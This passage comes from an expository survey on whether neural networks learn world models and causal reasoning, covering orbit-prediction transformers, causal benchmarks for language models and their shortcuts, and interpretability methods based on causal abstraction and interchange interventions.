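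These scores probably understate how much the transformer learned about the board by predicting moves. An untrained transformer scored no worse, at 0.71 and 0.84. But on a real task, judging which colour had more discs, the trained transformer reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%.

The evidence about planets is stronger. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and the sun as

F = G × m1 × m2 / r²,

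where m1 and m2 are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest. It did badly. They then trained it on the forces in thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network can't learn the mass by watching. The researchers allowed for this by including two true forces from every system in the test.

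The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law all five times when it was applied to a very simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The examples were therefore sufficient for learning the law, at least for a learner given those quantities.

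Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models trained on plenty of physics text: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. The masses were fixed within each system, so a model needed only to find that the numbers were inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Most of the predictions for the remaining positions were poor. The test was small, with five solar systems and models from 2025, but it suggests that a model can be trained on text about a law and still fail to recognise a case of it.

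### How Newton's forces appeared

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure to particular choices in the network's design and made three changes.

The first concerned coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word with a random initial representation. The network therefore had to learn which bins were close together, and it never fully did. In the trained network, Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe for position had an R² of only 0.86 (1 would be perfect), and that a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network that represents positions so roughly can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead.

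This let small errors build up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own errors.

With both changes the network predicted well, but it had learned something closer to Kepler's ellipses than to Newton's force. When it could see up to 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The third change limited the network to the two latest positions. The probes then recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

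A standard approximation shows why this works. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. A network given 100 points can extend the curve they form, but two points show hardly any curve, so a network given only two predicts better if it computes the pull.

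The reply shows that transformers can represent Newtonian forces, but not that good prediction leads to them. The network with the longer memory predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's description. Newton's description appeared only after the researchers built in one of his assumptions, that a system's present state determines what it does next. As with width and brightness in the pictures of discs, both descriptions fitted the data, and an inductive bias determined which one the network learned.

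The reply's test was also easier in some ways than the original. Every sun had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues looked for the force with linear probes and did not repeat the extrapolation test, so they showed that the force was present in the network but not that the network would use it for a new task. Changing the network's internal activity would be one way to check whether it would. They speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. This could be tested by knocking a planet onto a new orbit halfway through. The old positions would mislead a network that fits ellipses, but one that calculates forces should need only two positions recorded after the push.

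### The causal parrot argument

Unlike a record of orbits, the text a language model learns from includes statements about causes. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) nevertheless argue that language models "cannot be causal". They conjecture that when a model answers a causal question correctly, its training text already contained the relevant causal fact. For example, people who know that falling air pressure brings storms write about it, and a model can repeat the fact by learning which words go together, without learning how weather works. Zečević and colleagues formalize this idea with a structural causal model whose variables are causal facts about other systems. Their tests suggested that the models of the time were poor even at repeating such facts.

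One reply is that a repeated causal fact is still a causal fact. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from others and have never run a study. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out learning about interventions from text. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues went further and took the better results of larger models as a sign that the models were learning to infer causes. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) contrasts their view with the parrot argument.

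The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different abilities. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal knowledge from causal reasoning. A model that has read that smoking causes cancer has causal knowledge, which a doctor can use. Causal reasoning is the ability to work out an answer that nobody has written down. The parrot argument explains well how a model could have the knowledge without the reasoning, but its claim that models lack the reasoning is only a conjecture. Testing it requires questions whose answers are not in the training text.

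### Early benchmarks and their shortcuts

Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two of the first large tests of this kind. In Corr2Cause, a language model is told which variables are correlated and must decide whether a causal claim follows. The language models of 2023 did little better than guessing. In CLadder, a program creates a small causal model, calculates the answer to a question about it and puts the question into words. One question asks whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring, given that it rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of people who do. The ten types of question cover the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. GPT-4 answered 62% of these yes-or-no questions correctly.

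By 2026 the leading reasoning models regularly scored above 90% on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues investigated why and found that many of its questions can be answered with a shortcut. For questions about the average effect of a treatment, comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the right answer. The same kind of comparison made asthma look protective in the pneumonia records, but it works in CLadder because hidden common causes seldom reverse the answer there.

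A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 87% on CLadder using only superficial features of the questions. Four language models that had probably never seen CLadder scored between 52% and 64%, and all exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples. When Clarke and colleagues also deleted the description of the causal structure, which is needed to justify an answer properly, the scores of five leading models fell by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points.

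Clarke and colleagues think the leading models most likely picked up the shortcuts from copies of CLadder in their training data. That is plausible, since the data set has spread widely, but the results can be explained without it. A model that had never seen CLadder might also compare the two percentages, because that is a natural first guess when nothing suggests a hidden common cause. It is safer to conclude that a high score on CLadder is poor evidence of causal reasoning, whether or not the model saw the data set in training.

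Clarke and colleagues add that models with high scores on CLadder do no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar wording. This result may overstate the models' weakness, because Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the existing data sets in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, classed CounterBench's questions as ambiguous. They also show that shortcuts arise easily. Of the problems they first generated about interventions and counterfactuals, 57.9% could be answered with a simpler calculation from a lower level of the hierarchy.

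### Separating wording from structure

To test whether models rely on familiar words, Yu and Zhou replaced the names of variables with X1, X2 and so on. "Smoking" might become X1 and "cancer" X2, while the percentages stay the same. A model that reasons from the percentages should give the same answers as before.

| Test | Models | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, questions about interventions | 5 small | 61.8% | 54.2% |
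| CLadder, questions about interventions | 9 large | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| CRASS, everyday counterfactuals | 9 large | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE, everyday causes and effects | 9 large | 81.1% | 63.0% |

The losses on CLadder were largest for subjects on which people have strong causal beliefs, reaching 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking. This fits the idea that models answer partly from what they have read. The larger losses on the other two tests are much weaker evidence for this, because Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in those tests, which removed information needed to answer the questions. However well someone reasons, they can't say what happens when X1 falls into X2.

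Even on CLadder, part of the loss may come from garbled sentences. One altered question reads "Will X3 a sister increase the chance of low X2?" Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar can't be the main explanation, because accuracy didn't fall on questions about simple observation. But the small models had scored only 51% on those questions before the change, so their accuracy had little room to fall. All the models in the table also had to answer without first working through the problem. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder. The results are therefore good evidence that open-weight models depend on familiar words when they answer immediately, but weaker evidence about models that reason at length.

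*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the answer to "Do umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon?" is no, and the answer to "Does the monsoon cause both umbrella sales and traffic jams?" is yes. The model is trained on one question from each pair and tested on the other, so it will answer wrongly if it relies on the resemblance between them.

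Wang and colleagues tested only Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. Before training, it scored between 53% and 63% on three kinds of causal structure. Training on the answers alone raised none of these scores by as much as three points, while training that also included the reasoning brought them to between 69% and 89%. Gradually removing the reasoning steps during training brought them to between 76% and 90%. The improved models still relied partly on wording. When the researchers inserted an irrelevant passage before the reasoning, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the model trained with full reasoning and 9 points for the one trained with the gradual method. The training also taught the model a fixed form of argument for each structure, so the results show that a small model can learn to apply such arguments to new events, but not that it would find them on its own.

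### Agents that choose their own experiments

In all these tests the question contains the evidence, but a scientist also has to decide what evidence to collect. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tests this ability by giving a language model a failing system to repair, such as a greenhouse whose output has dropped. The model can change about 25 controls and measure 26 signals, and it has 15 experiments to find a remedy. The names and the story are realistic, but a program assigns each control's causal role at random. The model therefore can't have read the answer anywhere, and it may be misled if it relies on general knowledge.

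Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the recommended repair and the explanation are good enough. The repair must achieve at least 90% of the improvement from the best known repair. The explanation must correctly identify the signal that marks the hidden cause, the signals that are merely correlated with the problem, and the direction in which each effective control works. Averaged over three runs, they accepted 43% of the answers from GPT-6 Astra, 32% from GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% from Claude Opus 5.5. They accepted less than 4% from Gemini 3.1 Pro and from each of the open-weight models.

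Because a program contains the true causes, Chen and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. The table gives the percentage of first-run investigations that reached each stage.

| Model | Tested an effective control by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
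| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The two GPT-6 models usually found an effective control but often missed the right dose or a second control that was also required. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed at an earlier step, sometimes because the correlations pointed in the wrong direction. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or of those where a treatment helped one group and harmed another. The models did better on systems where a control improved the reported reading but not the real outcome, as a perfect fake would in the diamond vault. GPT-6 Astra repaired 78% of these.

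Part of the difficulty was that, at each turn, a model received only the latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the whole history, the share of accepted answers rose from 41% to 56%.

These results count against the strongest version of the parrot argument, since the training text contained no causal facts about these systems for a model to repeat. But a repair alone is limited evidence of causal understanding. A simple program that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them repaired about 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The program was poor at explaining the cause, and so were many of the models, which gave a correct explanation for only 55% of their working repairs.

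Answering a clear causal question turned out to be a separate skill from repairing a system. In a second part of the test, the models received specific questions and could collect data before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever repaired a system, but it scored up to 90% on the main set of questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored at most 77%.

Other tests from 2026 also rank the newest models in different orders. *CausalDS* (2026) tests agents that analyse data. GPT-6 Astra came first in one of its rankings but fourth in another, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable and a DeepSeek model. In *CausalGame* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6, a point more than the older Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.4. GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.7 in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), where models write open-ended accounts of what would have happened if something had been different, but its score of 64.6 was far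 from perfect. Because rankings differ so much between tests, a single score for a model's "causal reasoning" would be misleading.

### Training models on causal problems

If models reason badly about causes because they have had little practice, training should help. Dai and colleagues generated 66,603 practice problems of 18 types, covering all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. They wrote the problems in mathematical notation, computer code and ordinary stories, and removed many that could be solved with shortcuts.

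| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 53.0% |
| Olmo3-7B | 24.4% | 38.2% |

The larger Qwen3-32B scored 34.9% without this training, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.1%. Some types of question remained hard. On questions about how likely it is that an outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause, Qwen3-8B improved from 18.5% to only 36.9%.

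The same program produced the practice problems and the test, so the objection to CLadder could apply here too. Dai and colleagues partly answer it with seven tests from other sources, on which their models did 8.1% better on average than models trained on two rival sets of causal problems. But one of the seven was CLadder, where a higher score may only mean that the models had learned to use the shortcuts better. More encouragingly, the trained models' stated reasoning also agreed better with their answers in medicine and law, which the training had not targeted.

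Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) go further in *CauSim* to rule out the use of remembered facts. They have a language model write small simulators, one variable at a time, and give the variables meaningless four-letter names. Running a simulator gives the correct answer to any question about it, including counterfactual ones that no real experiment could settle. Models trained on these simulators improved on unseen medical problems and did better than larger models from the same family without this training.

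This is good evidence that language models can learn a method of causal reasoning that carries over to new subjects. But Astorga and colleagues describe every causal mechanism in the problem, so the model only has to calculate the consequences. Discovering a mechanism from data is much harder, just as discovering Newton's law of gravity from the orbits was much harder than using it to calculate an orbit.

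### Errors that people make and models don't

So far, this section has judged models by whether they reach the correct answer. But people's causal judgments depart from the formal rules in systematic ways, so a model that reasons correctly may match people less well. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 university students on the same 11 judgments, each about two independent causes of one effect.

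Rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet, for example. If the lawn is wet, finding out that the sprinkler was on should make rain less likely, because the sprinkler already explains the water. This is called *explaining away*, and Dettki and colleagues measured it as

P(rain given a wet lawn and no sprinkler) − P(rain given a wet lawn and a sprinkler).

The difference was about 0.1 for the students and much larger for most models. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) had found the effect in 27 of 30 models, 24 of which showed it more strongly than people did.

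To see what might lie behind the difference, Dettki and colleagues fitted a small causal model to each set of judgments:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m1)^C1 × (1 − m2)^C2.

C1 and C2 are each 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m1 and m2 are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Suppose that rain and the sprinkler are each present half the time, each wets the lawn with probability 0.8, and nothing else wets it. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain is 0.96/(0.96 + 0.80), or about 0.55, which is 0.45 lower.

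If each cause works only half the time and something else wets the lawn with probability 0.4, the two probabilities become 0.64 and 0.55. The difference falls to 0.09, close to the students' figure. Weak explaining away may be sound reasoning by someone who assumes that the story is incomplete. Most of the models largely ignored unstated causes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored them almost completely.

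The students also tended to think one cause more likely when the other was present, even with no information about the effect and although the instructions described the causes as independent. This error is harder to defend, because allowing for other causes of a wet lawn doesn't justify it. It would make sense only if the students suspected a hidden link between the causes, as Rehder and Burnett's participants may have done. Most models avoided the error, but a minority made it as people do.

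The experiment did not specify how strong the causes were, so neither the models' nor the people's answers could be scored against correct probabilities. Most of the models followed the stated rules more strictly than people did. Irrelevant text in the prompt weakened explaining away in many of the models, though reasoning step by step largely restored it.

Models don't always keep to what they have read. In *METER* (2026), they did worse than people at answering causal questions about a passage. On questions about interventions and counterfactuals, they often relied on claims that the passage did not support. These claims accounted for up to half of Gemini 3 Flash's errors.

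A model trained to copy people's judgments would learn to link independent causes, which is no use to a doctor who has checked that two risk factors are unrelated. But a patient's notes rarely list everything that could have caused the illness, and Dettki and colleagues warn that the models may fail in such cases because they follow the stated rules so strictly. There the students' habit of allowing for unmentioned causes would be worth copying, even though it lowers their agreement with a textbook answer.

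## Testing whether a human concept does causal work inside a network

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to find Newton's force inside a network that predicts orbits, but a probe can find a quantity that the network never uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network small enough to show how this happens.

The network does a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. It receives two pairs of things and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both are pairs of equals or both are pairs of unequals. Chimpanzees can learn the task and pigeons have not. Let the inputs x1 and x2 be the first pair and x3 and x4 the second, each 0 or 1. The first layer computes

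h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3).

The second layer computes

k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = h1 + h2, k4 = h3 + h4,

and the output is

y = max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99k3 − 0.99k4).

An output of 0 means "alike", and anything above 0 means "not alike".

The sum h1 + h2 is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not. The difference h1 − h2 equals x1 − x2, so it shows which member of the first pair is larger. A linear probe for equality and one for the larger member would therefore both score 100%. But the second layer depends on h1 and h2 only through their sum, so the network uses whether the pair is equal and not which member is larger. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) give another network of this kind and conclude that probes cannot measure causal properties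 directly.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

To claim that a network uses a concept, a researcher has to say what the concept does. A natural hypothesis for the task with pairs is this algorithm:

- B1 is 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 if not.
- B2 is 1 if the second pair is equal and 0 if not.
- C, the answer, is 1 ("alike") if B1 and B2 are the same.

Both the algorithm and the network are structural causal models without noise, so a researcher can intervene on either. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if

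τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i)

for every intervention i in some chosen set. A researcher who changes the network, runs it and translates the result must get the same state as one who translates the change first and then runs the algorithm.

In this example, τ sets B1 to 1 if h1 = h2, sets B2 to 1 if h3 = h4, and sets C to 1 if y = 0. It ignores the second layer. An abstraction is *constructive* when, as here, each variable of the algorithm has a separate group of units.

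The algorithm is an abstraction of the network only for values of h1 and h2 that some input produces. No input of 0s and 1s can make both equal 1. If someone intervenes to set both to 1, τ maps them to "equal" for the first pair. If the second pair is also equal, the algorithm outputs "alike", but the network's output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "not alike".

### Swapping part of one run into another

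An *interchange intervention* uses only values the network actually produces, because it takes them from a run on another input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks one part of the network holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces that part's activity with its activity on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

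In the network for pairs, let the *base* input be (0, 0, 1, 0) and the *source* input be (1, 0, 0, 0). The researcher runs the network on the base input but replaces the values of h1 and h2 with the values they take on the source input.

| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | Output y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Base with the source's h1 and h2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | Alike |

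The algorithm predicts this result. In the base run B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, and changing B1 to the source's value of 0 makes both pairs unequal, so the answer becomes "alike". Neither original run gave that answer, so the swap can't have just copied the source's answer.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the matching swap. The 16 possible inputs make 256 combinations of base and source, and the hypothesis about B1 is right for all of them, an accuracy of 100%. A rival hypothesis might be that h1 and h2 hold the value of x1. It would be right only when the base and the source have the same x2, which happens in 128 of the 256 cases, so its accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing.

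Geiger, Lu and colleagues used the method on two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time, and an older type of network was right 46% of the time. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the steps of a logical algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results. They showed no such structure in the older network.

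A partial match is hard to interpret. If a network departs from an algorithm on one input, a second algorithm that includes this exception will fit perfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because a researcher can use it to attribute the network's wrong answer to misrepresenting an unequal pair as equal. Many philosophers hold that something can represent a property only if it can also misrepresent it.

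### Concepts spread over many neurons

Trained networks rarely keep a concept in its own group of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives an example in which two units should hold x1 and x2, and the output is 1 only if both are 1. The units instead hold

y1 = 0.94x1 + 0.34x2 and y2 = 0.94x2 − 0.34x1,

which are the same two values after a rotation by 20 degrees. If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1), moving only y1 across leaves a state that corresponds to inputs of about 0.12 and 0.68. If the researcher first rotates the state back, then swaps x1 and then rotates forward again, the result is exactly the state for (0, 1).

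A method called *distributed alignment search* looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher decides how many rotated coordinates to give each concept, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation until swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. Geiger and other colleagues applied the method to a network that had learned the task with pairs. They could not match the algorithm to any groups of neurons, but they could match it to rotated coordinates of one layer.

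The search in this method maximises the accuracy of the swaps, which is also used to test the hypothesis, so a high score may reflect the flexibility of the map as well as the structure of the network.

### How an unlimited map can match anything

A rotation is a mild change of coordinates, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function of each layer, the test excludes almost nothing. Their theorem assumes the following:

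- The possible inputs can be numbered one after another, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

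Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task matches the network perfectly, even after interchange interventions. The second assumption fails for the hand-built network, whose first layer gives the same state for the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). But Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers almost certainly satisfy this assumption before training, if they compute with unlimited precision.

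The map used in the proof encodes the whole input in every coordinate. Suppose a larger network for the same task has a different layer state for each of the 16 inputs. If the inputs are numbered so that the base (0, 0, 1, 0) is 2 and the source (1, 0, 0, 0) is 8, the map turns the layer's state on the base into (2, 2) and its state on the source into (8, 8). The first coordinate is supposed to hold B1, but because it identifies the whole input, anyone can calculate B1 from it, or any variable of any other algorithm.

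Swapping the first coordinate gives (8, 2), which no input produces. The map has to turn this pair back into a state of the network, and because the pair never occurs in an ordinary run, whoever builds the map can choose the state. The algorithm outputs "alike" for (8, 2), so the builder picks a state from which the network also outputs "alike". The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. There are infinitely many, so every mixed pair can have its own and the map remains invertible. The map then does the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to turn a chosen state into an output.

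Flexible maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences in which Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi then gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, swaps were 100% accurate in untrained models of every size, with random weights. These models could not do the task at all, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

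However, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. On the task with pairs, accuracy for the hypothesis that a network holds the first input stayed at about 50% even with a non-linear map. The map was apparently too small to do what the theorem proves is possible, so a perfect map may exist even if no one can find it.

### Rocks that run programs

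The theorem revives an argument about minds and computers. Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out the computation of every *finite-state automaton*, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them. A simple automaton might alternate between states A and B. A rock changes slightly from moment to moment and never returns to exactly the same condition. If "A" stands for its condition at the first, third and fifth moments, and "B" for its condition at the second, fourth and sixth, then the rock passes through A, B, A, B, A, B. If having a mind means carrying out the right computation, it is hard to see why the rock doesn't have one.

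Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the rock matches only one run of the automaton. A system carries out a computation only if it would also have moved through the right states from a different starting state. Chalmers added that the states of most interesting computations have several parts, each of which must correspond to a part of the physical system. He concluded that carrying out such a computation "places a very strong constraint on the system".

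In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the steps a given automaton takes as it runs a program. That may be enough to challenge theories of consciousness, but it matters less here because researchers who study a network want to know what it would do with other inputs, which they can't learn from one recorded run.

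Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise by comparing what the network and the algorithm would do under interventions on their parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, since it meets all of Chalmers's conditions on causes and counterfactuals and still matches every suitable network to every algorithm for its task. The theorem depends on what counts as a part. If a part had to be a group of neurons, the proof would fail, but so would the match with the trained network that needed a rotation. Once rotated coordinates count as parts, we need some further reason to exclude stranger kinds of parts.

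The result is less extreme than the claim that a rock runs every program, because the network must already give the right answers and the map may not alter its inputs or outputs. But the test can't distinguish between different algorithms that give the same answers, and researchers look inside a network to learn which algorithm it uses.

### Three ways to limit the map

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. One reason, besides convenience, is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, so it can easily use any concept that a weighted sum can extract from them. Researchers have found linear directions in language models for concepts including sentiment, grammar and truth. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had turned out to be non-linear.

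Some smaller networks store information in a form that a linear search would miss. One set of recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, encoded each symbol in the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. Searching only for linear forms also assumes part of the answer, because researchers are still trying to discover how networks store concepts.

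Another remedy is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. In Pythia with 410 million parameters, a map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's own success at the task. Training seems to have moved the variable into a form that simple maps can read. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally, and nobody has a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it.

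The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* suggests that such a rule should require a map to take less work to produce than the computation it is meant to find. A list of whole numbers "runs" any program if the number N stands for the program's Nth step, but someone has to run the program to write down what each number stands for. For networks, a practical check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map fits equally well there, the match comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned.

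Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to ask whether a match predicts anything new. They accept that a network carries out an algorithm even when the match between them is strange, because each match gives real control over the network, but they deny that every match explains the network's behaviour. For example, a circuit might have two inner variables, one that records whether the first pair is equal and one that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Neither variable records whether the second pair is equal, but the two agree exactly when it is, so a translation can supply the missing B2. To "set" this B2 to "unequal", however, a researcher has to rewire the circuit so that its final answer is "alike" whenever the first pair is unequal, and few people would say that the circuit has the concept.

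Tests of generalisation separate such cases. A child who really compares two relations, and succeeds with shapes and faces, should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, because the only new step is seeing that the arrows differ. Huang and colleagues found that using linear maps to locate variables in a language model helps predict whether the model will answer correctly when a question changes in irrelevant ways, such as giving a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The non-linear maps that failed on new names would not help make this prediction.

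This is the best of the three remedies, because the map's designer cannot build the new cases into it. But the result depends on which new cases the researchers try. The maps in the experiment with Juana and Kristi worked on new sentences with familiar names, so they would have passed a test that used only those names.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models work in the same way, without proposing an algorithm for either. The method makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task, then checks whether one model's variants can be told apart from the other model by their representations. A score of 1 means they can't be told apart. On sentences like the one about Juana, pairs of models within the GPT-2 family scored 0.73 on average, pairs within the Pythia family scored 0.92, and pairs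 from different families scored 0.13. This agrees with earlier work that traced the two families' methods by hand. An explanation of a small model might therefore carry over to a larger one, but someone still has to find that explanation first.

### Linear maps can find false concepts too

Even tests restricted to linear maps can mislead. In November, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like a single concept.

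Their first example concerns grammar. After "The man next to the counter" or "The woman next to the counter", a language model expects "is". Suppose that one coordinate, s, controls the verb, with −1 for "is" and +1 for "are". Another coordinate, d, records the subject's gender, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and has no connection to anything later in the network. Both sentences have s = −1. Now consider the absurd hypothesis that the network uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", and define the linear map

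p = d and q = s − d.

For the man, p = −1 and q = 0. If a researcher changes p to the woman's value of 1, keeps q = 0 and translates back, the result is d = 1 and s = p + q = 1. The network now continues with "are", as the absurd hypothesis predicts. But d does nothing in the network. The output changed because translating back through the map changed s along with d.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They prove that an invertible linear map can always produce one if some direction separates the inputs by the supposed concept, some direction controls the output, and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to their spread. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In the language model Pythia-1B, they found a map that made gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

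Nobody would seriously propose that hypothesis, but the second example from Sutter, Yao and colleagues had appeared in a published benchmark as a plausible one. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model has a variable for this carry, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had not found such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets about 99% of these sums right. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues followed the rotation with a linear change to just two coordinates, swapping values worked well.

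Two main results suggested that this variable was a parasite. First, the researchers moved the model's state to many points in the plane of those two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. In a genuine case, where the number of the subject controls the number of the verb, the two directions could line up. Second, deleting both coordinates lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs. This is strong evidence but not proof, because a model can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. In a further test, the same information about carrying could shift answers by amounts other than ten, and such shifts have nothing to do with carrying.

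These results show that successful swaps were poor evidence that Llama has a variable for carrying, but they don't rule one out. The diagnosis also depends on judging that the two directions work independently in the network, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues define independence only informally. In an earlier dispute over a similar point, Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap works through a direction that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a swap may affect directions that later layers ignore and still be faithful. Parasite features are harder to dismiss in this way, because the direction that controls the output can be one the network uses all the time.

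A swap shows that changing a variable is enough to change the answer, but not whether the network needs that variable. Swaps therefore need a second test, which deletes the variable or holds it fixed during an ordinary run. In the grammar example, holding d fixed would have changed nothing.

### When a group of coordinates keeps its meaning

Even if a researcher correctly matches a human concept to coordinates in one network, a second network trained on the same data may store the concept in different coordinates. The concept may also take up a *block* of several coordinates in both networks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) shows which differences between the networks leave the concept's causal meaning intact.

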